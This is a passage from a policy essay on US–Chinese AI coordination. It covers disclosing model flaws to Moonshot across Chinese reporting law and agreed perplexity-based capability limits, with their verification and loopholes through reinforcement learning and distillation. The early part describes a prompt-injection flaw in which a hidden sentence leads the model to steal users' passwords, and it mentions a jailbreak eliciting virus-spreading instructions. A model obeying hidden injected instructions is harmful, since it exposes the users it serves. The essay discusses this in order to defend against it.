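Chinese law could make it risky to warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in its model. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its network product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. It isn't clear whether a flaw in a model's behaviour counts, but a careful company would probably report it. Chinese officials could then know how to steal passwords from American users of the model before those users were protected. This is a realistic worry because Cursor, an American company, has used a version of Kimi. Anthropic could reduce the danger by warning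 the larger American users at the same time as the developer, though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

To repair the model, Moonshot would train it on examples in which it reads the hidden sentence and ignores it. Anthropic could explain the flaw freely. If it also sent examples written by Claude, its usage policy would forbid Moonshot to train on them without permission, but Anthropic could give that permission. The ban is easiest to remove at this step because Anthropic both made the rule and is offering the help.

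The last step may be the slowest, because somebody has to warn everyone who has already downloaded the model. According to Maxwell, the Trump administration has discussed making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Officials want to reduce reliance on those models, but Anthropic could also use a public list to see whom to warn.

A flaw in the model's safeguards against biological misuse would be harder to report. If Anthropic found a prompt that made the model explain how to spread a virus, sending that prompt to Moonshot could itself be dangerous, and American officials might object. Anthropic could instead send a general description, but that would give Moonshot little to test. Moonshot would have to rely much more on Anthropic's honesty, so the accusations would do more damage here than in the password case.

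### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, a far more demanding step than receiving warnings from each other. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for perplexity to be used as a shared measure. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

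Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the average loss per token, $L$, by the formula

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08. If the probability were 1/6, the perplexity would be 6 and the loss about 1.79; lower is better for both. Developers might agree that none of them would go below a perplexity of 6 until it could monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard (these figures are also invented). They would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in comparable units, since models divide text into tokens differently.

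Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published the company's loss figures over time and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through that stage.

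Distillation would get around the limit in much the same way. A laboratory could stop its initial training above the agreed perplexity and then train the model on Claude's replies. The model would become more capable, but the perplexity counted towards the limit would not change. If developers adopted Pachocki's measure, they would probably also need a rule about training on other developers' model outputs, which would make the dispute over distillation part of the negotiation.

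Whether American developers could do this without Chinese ones depends mainly on how long they would have to wait at each limit. The UK AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. If American developers stopped at a limit for three months and Chinese ones continued at the same speed, the Americans would still be one to four months ahead when they resumed. If they stopped for a year, the Chinese developers would end up five to eight months ahead. The estimate compares released models, and American developers have stronger unreleased ones, so the real margin may be larger. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had no newer American model to copy.

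American companies could therefore start alone, with short pauses. But in his September essay, Amodei talks about gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research, which is too long without either Chinese participation or some way to slow China down. He proposes both, with coordination among democracies as the second of three steps and global coordination as the third. But he would support a complete pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

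Chinese participation in an AI slowdown looked unlikely in September. Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both dismissed calls for one, and many in China saw the calls as an attempt to protect the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). A common limit might suit China better than that reaction implies, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait, giving others time to catch up. Officials in Washington may therefore be harder to persuade than those in Beijing, especially if they think the country that leads on AI "wins".

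Chinese developers' compliance would be easier to check when they publish a model's weights from before reinforcement learning, because anyone can then measure the model's perplexity. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT, so they would have to rely on the companies or on inspectors. But published weights can reveal a violation only after a developer has crossed a limit. To catch it beforehand, inspectors would need to see the developer's training runs.

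Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. Moonshot would probably not give an American team that access, and Anthropic could hardly give it to a Chinese team because the US government had recently ordered it to keep its newest models from its own foreign staff. Each country could use its own inspectors if both accepted the same procedure. Bucknall and colleagues' results suggest that rivals could work on such a procedure together at fairly low risk.

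Chinese developers would probably not join through a private deal with OpenAI or Anthropic. The only time one of them is known to have signed the same safety commitments as both companies was in Seoul in 2024, when two governments arranged for Zhipu to join. Anthropic has since accused Zhipu of copying Claude, and the US government has put Zhipu on the Entity List, so even a repeat of Seoul would now need more official protection.
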